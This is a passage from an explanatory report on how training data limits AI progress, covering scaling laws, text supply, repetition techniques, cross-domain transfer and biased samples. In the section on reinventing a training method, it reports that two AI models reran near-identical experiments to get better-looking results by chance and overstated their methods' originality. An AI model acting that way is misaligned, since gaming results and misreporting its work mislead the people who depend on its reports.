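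Those figures have since been revised. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The DeepMind team later confirmed that the program that chose the constants had stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded b enough to distort its predictions. The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With this value of b, halving the data error takes about 6.7 times as much data.

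The two fits give the following data errors for different amounts of text:

| Training tokens | Data error, 2022 fit | Data error, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion (GPT-3) | 0.221 | 0.132 |
| 3 trillion | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| 30 trillion | 0.059 | 0.025 |
| 300 trillion | 0.031 | 0.011 |

On the later fit, the first tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by 0.075, the second by 0.032 and the third by 0.014. The last row is a long extrapolation that assumes 600 times as much text as any model in the experiment trained on. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts larger runs less accurately the more computing power they use.

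Small differences in loss can still matter. DeepMind used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher used about the same computing power but had four times as many weights and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. According to the 2024 constants, Chinchilla's loss should be just 0.026 lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

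Training on more data also takes more computing power. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that a and b are nearly equal, so developers get the best results from a given amount of computing power by enlarging the model and the dataset together, at about 20 tokens per weight. The computing power required is roughly 6 × N × D. Halving both the size error and the data error would therefore take about 7.3 times as many weights, 6.7 times as much data and 49 times as much computing power.

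*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to language models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, and finds similar exponents. For a given computing budget, though, these models do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

### Why each improvement costs more than the last

The data error follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same percentage each time the data doubles, about 22% when b = 0.366. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that prediction depends on a very large number of separate skills and facts, and that a model learns each one only after seeing enough examples of it. The model therefore learns common ones first and increasingly rare ones as training data grows. The rarer ones take more data to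 learn, and each improves fewer predictions.

Suppose the most common boiler fault accounts for 61 percent of callouts, the second most common for 15 percent, and the kth most common for 0.61/k². Suppose also that a model needs 100 examples to learn a fault. Two million callout records would contain at least 100 examples of each of the 110 most common faults, and the faults the model hadn't learned would make up about 0.55 percent of callouts. To learn 220 faults, the model would need eight million records, because the 220th fault is only a quarter as common as the 110th. The unlearned faults would then make up about 0.28 percent of callouts, so four times the data would halve the error.

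Michaud and colleagues let the frequency of the kth most common skill be proportional to 1/k^(α+1), for any positive α. The number of skills a model learns from D examples, n, is then proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the remaining error is proportional to n^(−α). The error is therefore proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)), which is a power law. The boiler example has α = 1 and an exponent of one half. If α is 0.4, the exponent is about 0.29, close to DeepMind's original figure, and halving the error requires learning about 5.7 times as many skills from about 11 times as much data.

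"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its theory by training small networks on a set of 500 puzzles, using from 10,000 to 5 million examples. Each puzzle asked whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even, and some puzzles came up far more often than others. The average error fell smoothly as the data increased, roughly as the theory predicts. On a single puzzle, however, a network made no progress below a certain amount of data and solved it above that amount, so the smooth curve was an average of many sudden improvements.

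Michaud and colleagues found a less tidy pattern in real text. Across language models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a particular size, but on most it fell gradually. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills at once, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute. The theory also predicts a data exponent of a/(a+1), where a is the exponent for model size. The 2024 fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a = 0.348, so the data exponent should be about 0.26, well below the 0.366 they found.

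Related explanations don't require separate skills. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) suggests that networks learn the patterns that account for the most variation first, and that the structure of the data determines the exponent. Random data with a simple bell-curve distribution gives an exponent of one half, so halving the error would take only four times as much data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives power laws from a mathematical model of how data clusters. Separate skills like those Michaud and colleagues describe appear in one of the model's two regimes. If the exponent depends on the data, the boiler firm can't use one measured on web text. It would have to train models on different fractions of its own records and measure how the error changes.

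### A fact in one document out of ten million

Suppose one web document in ten million explains what a particular error code means on a discontinued boiler. The largest web collection that Hoffmann and colleagues used had 604 million documents, so about 60 would contain the fact. If a model needs 60 examples to learn it, the collection is just large enough. If it needs 600, the developer has to find another 5.4 billion documents of the same kind, about 540 of which will contain the fact. Nearly all the rest will repeat what the model has already learned.

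A developer who knew about the gap could look for those 540 documents directly, or give the model the boiler's manual to consult. Either would take far less work than enlarging the whole collection. But nobody has a list of all the rare facts a model will need, and collecting everything is a way to get them without one.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, was an early test of how a fact's rarity in training data affects whether models know it. The researchers counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and the subject of its answer. Models were much more accurate when there were many such documents, and experiments indicated that the documents helped cause this accuracy. The paper estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the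 rarest facts. Letting a model look up relevant documents reduced the problem.

Looking things up works well when the rare pattern is a fact in a manual, such as an error code. It helps less when the pattern is a skill, such as recognising from a customer's description that two faults have happened at once. Such a skill may also be worth more to the firm than its effect on the average loss indicates, because an engineer can probably diagnose the common faults without help.

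### The stock of human text

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that public text written by people could supply about 300 trillion tokens good enough for training, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts some text more than once because developers can train on it repeatedly, so the amount of distinct text is smaller. Epoch AI gave an 80 percent chance that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

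The date when developers run out of text depends on what kind of models they build. Training on 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of computing power during training, but a smaller model costs less to run afterwards, so developers often "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text. Epoch AI projected that the stock of text would last until 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of five, but only until 2025 with a factor of 100. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models are now overtrained by up to a factor of 100. This suggests an early date, though companies publish too little about their datasets for outsiders to say whether it has passed.

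In 2022, Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It later revised the forecast, partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training material than collections of books and scientific papers. This raised its estimate of the amount of high-quality text fivefold. Evidence that models can be trained on the same text several times raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The supply of usable text therefore depends on training methods as well as on how much people have written.

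The supply of new text is growing slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web data grows by 3 percent, while the computing power developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. At 3 percent a year, the web would take 23 years to double and about 64 years to reach 6.7 times its current size. AI also wrote some of the new text. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) reports that Pew found signs of AI writing in over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT came out.

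Companies have started looking for text elsewhere. In July 2026, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, and that some booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. A million different books of 100,000 words each would contain about 125 billion tokens, or 0.04 percent of Epoch AI's estimated stock. Adding them would hardly change the data error in the formula. The purchases make more sense as a way to improve quality and coverage, since many old books have never been online.

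Some languages have much less text than others. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content. If it made up the same share of usable text, there would be about 4 trillion tokens of Chinese. Stan also reports that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress at once. Epoch AI calculated that developers could keep improving their models by enlarging them without adding data, and that the gains would level off only after matching what a hundredfold increase in computing power normally brings. The prediction error of OpenAI's models has also fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain. The web grows by 3 percent a year, which is too slow to explain this. Synthetic data and better methods of training on existing text may be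 part of the reason.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest such method is to train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula in which the first repeat helps almost as much as new text and later repeats help less and less. Too much repetition can also do harm, which the formula never predicts. A network that sees the same sentences too many times overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise them and its loss on new text goes up.

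Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with very little text but unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as Patel estimates a person hears and reads by adulthood. With standard settings, repeating the text and enlarging the model helped at first and then led to overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss with these settings was about 3.75.

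They then increased weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if training on the data repeatedly reinforces it, so the model tends to lose quirks it learned from individual sentences. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models did better again, and extrapolating the trend gave an estimated loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

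Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further by training several copies of a model, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they saw the text, and combining their predictions. This may work because each copy happens to pick up different patterns. They estimated that using both techniques with an unlimited number of infinitely large models could lower the loss to 3.17, and that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. The best combination they trained had five models of 1.4 billion weights each, and the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match that.

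Running five models for every answer would take a lot of computation, but it may not be necessary. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used eight combined models to write new text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The small model kept 83 percent of the benefit of combining the models.

Kim and colleagues also reported a much larger gain in mathematics. They took a small pretrained model made by Meta and continued training it on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. Eight models trained this way and combined averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 percent for one model trained on the full collection. They count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed. But the model trained on the full collection used another team's settings. Better settings and repeated passes over the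 data had by themselves raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent, so they would probably have helped with the full collection too, and the true reduction is likely to be smaller.

Lovelace and colleagues studied when repetition stops paying. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, going through the text up to 16 times. The simplest version of their formula adds one more term to the loss:

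P × R × N/U

R is the number of extra passes through the text, U is the number of distinct tokens, and P measures how prone the training method is to overfitting. The penalty grows with every extra pass and is larger for large models and small datasets. Strong weight decay lowered P by about 70 percent, but it made models slightly worse when they saw each text only once, so it is useful only when data is scarce.

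A full version of the formula gave useful advice. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computing power, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula recommends a model with 700 million weights and ten passes, because it treats repeated text as new. Lovelace and colleagues' formula recommends 2.2 billion weights and three passes. When they trained both, the first had a perplexity of 20.4 and the second 17.7. (Perplexity is e^L, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.)

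Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, a smaller model and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the earlier team's starting constants, which came from DeepMind's training runs instead of the team's own. With constants fitted to the team's own runs, the two analyses agreed.

A third technique hides part of the text so that a model can't rely as easily on memorised wording. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both normal passages and copies with random tokens blanked out. The models had 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, and all already used strong weight decay. With 100 million distinct tokens, the technique cut the largest model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317. Across datasets of 200 million to 400 million tokens, it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

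The improvement was largest where the preceding words were unusual, such as rare names, mixed scripts and broken-up words. Xu and colleagues also report that the score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45 to 55 percent, which is only five points above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Their experiments also revealed a flaw in the original scaling formula when data is scarce. Large models gained more than small ones when the data grew from 100 million to 400 million tokens, but the formula predicts equal gains because it adds the error from limited model size to the error from limited data. A formula in which the two errors interact was typically off by 0.006 in predicting the losses at 400 million tokens, compared with 0.031 for the original.

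All three teams used far less data than the leading companies, which train on tens of trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues expect their gains to persist at larger scales, but they base this on just four dataset sizes, the largest with 1.6 billion tokens. The small scale does make the results more relevant to specialised domains. If each of the boiler firm's two million records runs to about 100 tokens, the firm has 200 million tokens, which is one of the sizes Kim and colleagues tested.

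### What "rich" means in numbers

The estimates of how much data it takes to halve the data error now vary widely:

| Fit | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the data error |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023 | 0.35 | 7 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.37 | 6.7 times |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 0.23–0.24 | 18–20 times |
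| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 0.125 | 256 times |

Much of the disagreement between the last two comes from the irreducible error. Kim and colleagues' curves level off at a loss of about 1.9, while Xu and colleagues' levels off at 0.3, which leaves far more error that data could remove. Neither team measured losses close to these levels, so both figures are guesses. Over the range they measured, the curves nearly agree. Going from 200 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by about 0.23 on both, using Kim and colleagues' results with strong weight decay. A developer can therefore predict the benefit of doubling a dataset much better than that of multiplying it by a thousand. The irreducible error may also be much higher than it is for text in domains where outcomes depend heavily on chance.

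The argument that AI will keep improving where data is rich assumes that such domains keep supplying examples. On these figures, a steady supply isn't enough for steady improvement. If the boiler firm has collected two million records in ten years and keeps adding 200,000 a year, the next doubling would take ten years, the one after that twenty, and the one after that forty. Each doubling would cut its data error by 15 to 22 percent on all but the last of the fits in the table. For the error to fall by the same percentage each year, the number of records would also have to grow by a constant percentage each year.

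An extra record also reduces the error most when there are few records. If the firm had ten times as many, each new one would reduce the error by only about a twentieth as much. A domain that has just begun to collect data can therefore improve quickly, while one that already has an enormous amount may gain little from more of the same kind. It can still improve with better data or a better way of learning from the data it has. If the 3.75-fold saving in data that Kim and colleagues achieved carried over to boiler records, it would help the firm more than another 27 years of callouts. But the firm would get that gain only once, and another gain of that size would require another invention.

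## Whether skill carries over from data-rich to data-poor domains

The boiler firm could start from a model trained mostly on code, textbooks and other trades' records, instead of waiting decades for its own records to double. Researchers call it transfer when training in one domain improves a model's performance in another.

Much of the dispute depends on how well skill transfers from data-rich domains to data-poor ones. If it transfers well, a domain doesn't need rich data of its own. AI would get better at boiler repair and nursing as general models improved, and the data-scaling view would apply to far more of the economy than code and mathematics. If it transfers poorly, Reed is right that AI will improve one domain at a time as practice data arrives, and someone will have to collect that data for every domain. Forethought's argument depends less on transfer, because its efficient learning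 method could learn each job from scratch, though a learner that already knew more would need less practice. Robotics developers also rely on transfer when they train robots on videos of people.

### A limit on the error in a new domain

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the standard mathematical result in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). It covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a boiler's pump has failed. Suppose a model learned on one make of boiler, S, and the firm now uses it on another make, T. For any rule h that the model might have learned,

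error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + d(S, T) + λ

In words, the error in the new domain is at most the error in the old one, plus the distance d between the domains, plus λ, the error that no shared rule avoids. The distance d is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules the model could have learned, between how often the two rules disagree in one domain and how often they disagree in the other. The term λ is the sum of the error rates in the two domains for the single rule that does best across both.

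Suppose the model is wrong on 5 percent of callouts for the old make. The best shared rule is wrong on 2 percent for the old make and 4 percent for the new, so λ is 6 percent. The model and the shared rule disagree only when one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 7 percent of callouts for the old make. If d is 10 percent, they disagree on at most 17 percent for the new make. The shared rule is wrong on 4 percent there, so the model is wrong on at most 21 percent, which is the sum of its error on the old make (5), d (10) and λ (6).

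More records from the old make reduce only the 5 percent. Even if that fell to zero, the limit would still be 16 percent.

The firm can estimate d without any diagnoses from the new make, because d depends only on what the cases look like, but it needs those diagnoses to estimate λ. Suppose error code E5 appears on 20 percent of callouts for both makes, and it always means a broken pump on one and never on the other. If the records don't include the make, the cases look identical and d is zero. But any rule will misdiagnose E5 on at least one make, so λ is at least 20 percent.

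Adding the make to the records lets one rule handle both makes, which lowers λ. But it also raises d to its maximum, because two rules could now agree about every boiler of the old make and disagree about every boiler of the new one. We couldn't tell which rule was right from data on the old make, however much we had. The limit then exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing. Large neural networks often have this problem because they can represent so many different rules.

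Transfer can still work well when the theorem guarantees nothing. Whether it does is a matter for experiment.

### Training on mathematics and testing on code

Companies usually train models on mathematics with a checker that marks the final answer, and on conversation with a reward model, a separate network trained on people's preferences between answers. If a skill then carries over to other subjects, it's hard to tell whether the subject or the scoring was responsible. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained a small Alibaba model with 4 billion weights using reinforcement learning. Each run used the same recipe and 5,000 prompts, which were either competition mathematics, general questions with known answers (mostly science), or open-ended chat. The reward model scored whole responses without access to the correct answers.

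| Prompts and scoring | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| General questions, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| General questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

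The first two tests measure the percentage of problems solved. AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the tested model's answer to a reference model's, corrected for answer length.

Mathematics training raised the coding score by 24.4 points, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. Chat training raised it by 23.8 points and improved mathematics nearly as much as mathematics training did. Open-ended quality, by contrast, rose most when the prompts were open-ended and a reward model did the scoring. Training on more checked questions did not produce the same gain. A model that another team had trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the mathematics model.

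A model with 8 billion weights also scored lower on AlpacaEval after training on mathematics with a checker (35.6) than after training on chat (63.6). A second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order, with 8.9 for the smaller mathematics model and 21.9 for the chat model.

The model in the coding result almost certainly learned to program in pretraining, and reinforcement learning on mathematics made it better at using that ability. It could hardly have learned Python from 5,000 competition problems. Yin and colleagues describe their subject as what such training "elicits" from a base model, and two of their other results fit this reading. Just 1,000 chat prompts brought the coding score to 83.5, and further prompts added nothing. And before any reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-weight model scored 32.9 on coding, well below the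 smaller model, then rose to 87.2 after mathematics training. Its low initial score probably reflected difficulty using its programming ability rather than a lack of it.

If so, the boiler firm would benefit only as far as pretraining had already covered boiler faults. The open-ended result is no more encouraging for the firm, because the chat model improved with the help of a reward model trained on a large dataset of human preferences, and nobody has collected such a dataset or trained such a model for boiler diagnoses.

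Not every skill carried over. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the small model scored 43.4 both before and after mathematics training with a checker. It scored 38.9 after training with a checker on the general questions, even though most of those were about science. Differences of a few points on that test may be due to chance. Training the model to copy 5,000 written conversations, without scoring its own attempts, caused a much larger drop on MATH500, from 71.6 to 46.2.

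All these models are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and they answered in a single turn without long reasoning. Larger models learn more in pretraining, so there may be more to elicit from them, but the experiment can't show how much more.

### Molecules unlike those in the training data

A better test would sort the cases by how far they are from anything the model trained on. Structural biologists can do this, because most known protein structures are in one public database. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein, and programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predict where on the protein a small molecule will bind. A benchmark called Runs N' Poses contains 2,600 pairs of a protein and a small molecule. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) uses three measures of how similar each pair is to the training data: one for the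 protein's sequence, one for the small molecule, and the benchmark's own, which takes account of the pocket where the molecule binds.

A prediction generally counts as a success only if the molecule's atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. On the whole benchmark, *Pearl* (2025) reports success rates of 74.4 percent for AlphaFold 3 and 85.2 percent for Pearl, the program it introduces. For the pairs least like the training data, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) gives these figures:

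| Program | Success on the least familiar pairs |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% |

The fall from 74.4 to 28.9 percent somewhat overstates the effect, because the higher figure counts the best of five predictions while the lower one counts only the prediction in which AlphaFold 3 was most confident. This difference in scoring is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points. The least familiar group also has only 90 molecules, so AlphaFold 3's lead over ESMFold2 is only one molecule.

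Some skill does carry over, since a program that placed molecules at random would almost never get within 2 ångströms. But AlphaFold 3's failures on this group were large. Its average error, counting successes, was 11.3 ångströms. The successes were off by at most 2 ångströms, so the failures must have averaged at least 15, which is longer than many drug molecules.

Older "docking" programs search for a good fit using formulas for how atoms attract and repel each other, rather than learning from examples of proteins. *PoseBusters* (2023) found that these programs did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar proteins, while the deep-learning programs of the time did worse on unfamiliar ones. This supports the missing-structure view, because the formulas people had supplied carried over to new proteins. But the learning programs have improved greatly since then, and the comparison didn't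 consider whether the predicted positions were physically plausible.

Even here, deciding what counts as unseen takes work. *BioEmu2* (2026) removed 584 pairs, more than a fifth of the benchmark, to avoid any overlap with training data. Scientists had deposited those structures in the database by the end of September 2021, but the database released them later. Outsiders can't make a check like this for language models, because their training data is mostly secret.

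### A language learned from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could read the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

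This transfer is impressive, since a few hundred pages would be useless to a network with no other training. A model trained on many languages can use them because it has already learned that verbs have subjects and that stories have an order.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues then tested which parts of the book had helped by separating its explanations of grammar from its translated example sentences. Almost all of the improvement came from the examples. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani, and a conventional translation model trained on the examples did about as well as a language model given the book. The models in both papers are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Newer models may benefit more from the explanations.

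Every model still needs some Kalamang, however, because the link between a word and its meaning is mostly arbitrary. A model can't work out the Kalamang word for "canoe" from English. The same goes for a new make of boiler. A general model may understand pumps, valves and heat flow, but if error code E5 means a blocked flue, it can only learn that from the manufacturer or from someone who has repaired that boiler. A single page of the manual might be enough. So transfer reduces the local data a model needs, by a lot in a domain that mostly shares its structure with others and by much less in one full of local facts.

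### Reinventing a recent training method

AI research has plenty of code to learn from but, as Forethought concedes, little data that shows research taste. To test whether models could invent something new in the field despite this gap, Epoch AI asked two models in October 2026 to invent a training technique as good as one that people had published after the models' training data ended (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

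The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). A model can't tell from a score what went wrong with an attempt, but a program that crashes also produces an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that SDPO turns such messages into detailed corrections without needing a stronger model as a teacher.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training, and at equal running time the figure was 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better-looking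 result by chance, and both described their methods as more original than they were.

The result looks like a failure to transfer knowledge from thousands of papers to a new one, but at least part of the difficulty lay in running a long experimental project. Newer models also fell short, though they probably had the SDPO paper in their training data and so didn't need to invent its method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, points to a somewhat different weakness. Agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers and did all the engineering unaided, but made no substantial progress on the questions.

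One technique is a small sample, and these abilities are changing quickly. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". AI has also produced new proofs of famous conjectures, so it doesn't lack originality in general. In mathematics, a model can learn from a proof checker within minutes that a step is wrong, whereas a training experiment takes hours and gives a noisy result.

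### A year of progress in freelance work

The most encouraging evidence for transfer comes from a test of ordinary paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

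| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November one from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In just over a year, the number of projects the best agent completed rose from about 6 to about 99.

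Jewellery design and floor plans are poor in data compared with code. The agents can't have memorised the answers, because Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private. So general improvement appears to have spread to a wide range of work that few people thought AI companies were concentrating on.

The gain should be read with caution, partly because some of it came from better working conditions. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. In 2025, about 18 percent of the agents' submissions included corrupted files and 36 percent were incomplete. An agent that learns to check its files before sending them will pass more projects in every field. That is a useful kind of transfer, but it doesn't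 improve the skills specific to a field, such as architecture.

The projects are also skewed towards work that suits AI. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required physical labour, conversation with a client, teamwork, or a long wait to see whether they had succeeded. Reed would expect AI to be worst at these jobs.

The scores also don't seem to come from one general ability. GPT-6 Astra, which almost completed ARC-AGI-3, scored about 21 percent on the freelance projects, roughly half of Fable 5.2's score. Longer jobs in the index aren't harder for AI. Agents take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but in July they still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

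Epoch AI got similarly mixed results when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four other models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

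### Transfer or wider training data

A company can't train on the answers to the freelance projects if they are kept private, but it can train on similar work. It could hire a hundred jewellers to design rings, just as OpenAI has reportedly paid former bankers to build financial models. A model trained on several hundred of those designs could do well on a private ring project without using anything it had learned about code.

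Under Ben-David's limit, a company can lower the error on freelance work by getting better at what it already trains on or by moving its training data closer to freelance work. Both raise the score on the index, but only the first would help a boiler firm that nobody has collected data for.

Claude Fable 5 took both tests. It completed 15.8 percent of the freelance projects, but its attempt at a new training technique brought no improvement. Wider training data could explain the difference, since a company can buy examples of commercial design and animation but not of a method that hasn't been invented. However, the model might also transfer skills well and not yet be able to manage a long research project, so the comparison is weak evidence for either explanation.

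An experiment could separate the explanations. A company would train two models with the same recipe and the same total amount of data. One model's data would include jewellery design. For the other, the company would replace everything on jewellery design, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, with more material from other fields. Both models would then attempt the same private ring projects. Suppose an earlier model completed 10 percent of them, the model with jewellery data 40 percent, and the model without it 34 percent. Transfer would then account for 24 of the 30 percentage points gained, or 80 percent of the gain. If the model without jewellery data completed only 13 percent, transfer would account for a tenth of the gain.

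The company should repeat this with small and large models and for several kinds of work. If the data-scaling view is right, transfer's share should grow with model size, but if Reed's argument is right, it should stay low, at least for work that the web describes but doesn't record.

Removing a subject completely is difficult, since people mention rings in novels, chemistry lessons and insurance claims, and training a leading model twice would be very expensive. Companies already know which of the 23 kinds of freelance work they have bought data for, so a cheaper option would be to publish that list beside their scores for each kind. If the scores rose just as fast where they had bought no data, that would be good evidence of transfer. It wouldn't be conclusive, because companies may buy data for the work that is hardest for models, which would hide some of the data's effect.

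## When plentiful data is unrepresentative or cannot predict the outcome

A company that buys examples of a kind of work can still buy unrepresentative ones. The boiler firm's records come from householders who rang for an engineer. Low water pressure is a much rarer cause of "no heating" among them than among people who use the phone app. Scaling laws don't predict the errors this gap causes, because they describe a model's error on new cases from the same source as its training data. Statisticians have studied this problem for much longer than AI researchers, mainly through opinion polls.

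### What a biased sample is worth

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how much damage a biased sample does to an average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers a population of N people, of whom n give an answer:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The error is the gap between the average answer in the data and the true average in the population. The first term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and giving a particular answer. It is close to zero if a lottery decides who takes part, but not if people with one opinion are more willing to respond. The middle term shrinks as more of the population answers, and reaches zero when everybody does. The last term, σ, is the spread (standard deviation) of the answers, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly.

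Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He roughly guesses that all the polls in the final weeks together reached up to 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If voters are evenly split on Donald Trump, but 1.05 percent of his opponents and only 0.95 percent of his supporters answer the pollsters, the correlation between supporting him and answering is about −0.005. The error is then 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, and the polls put his support at 47.5 percent. A random sample of 400 people typically has an error of the same size, because 0.5/√400 is also 0.025, so the 2.3 million answers estimate his support about as accurately as 400 random ones.

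A pollster who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error below a tenth of a point, when the correct figure is about five points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

Meng based the correlation ρ on a large election survey; there was no single poll of 2.3 million people. He could calculate it only after the votes were counted. Nobody can calculate ρ from the survey alone, because the survey contains no information about people who didn't take part.

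Covering a large part of the population doesn't always help either. With a correlation of 0.05, which many researchers would consider negligible, answers from half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would estimate the average no more accurately than 400 random ones. But a large dataset can still be more accurate than a small survey. Meng compares a survey of 1 percent of the population, with a 60 percent response rate, to an administrative file that covers 80 percent. The file gives the better average unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's, or about 13 times if the file covers only half the population. A register that records nearly everyone, such as a register of deaths, therefore avoids most of the problem.

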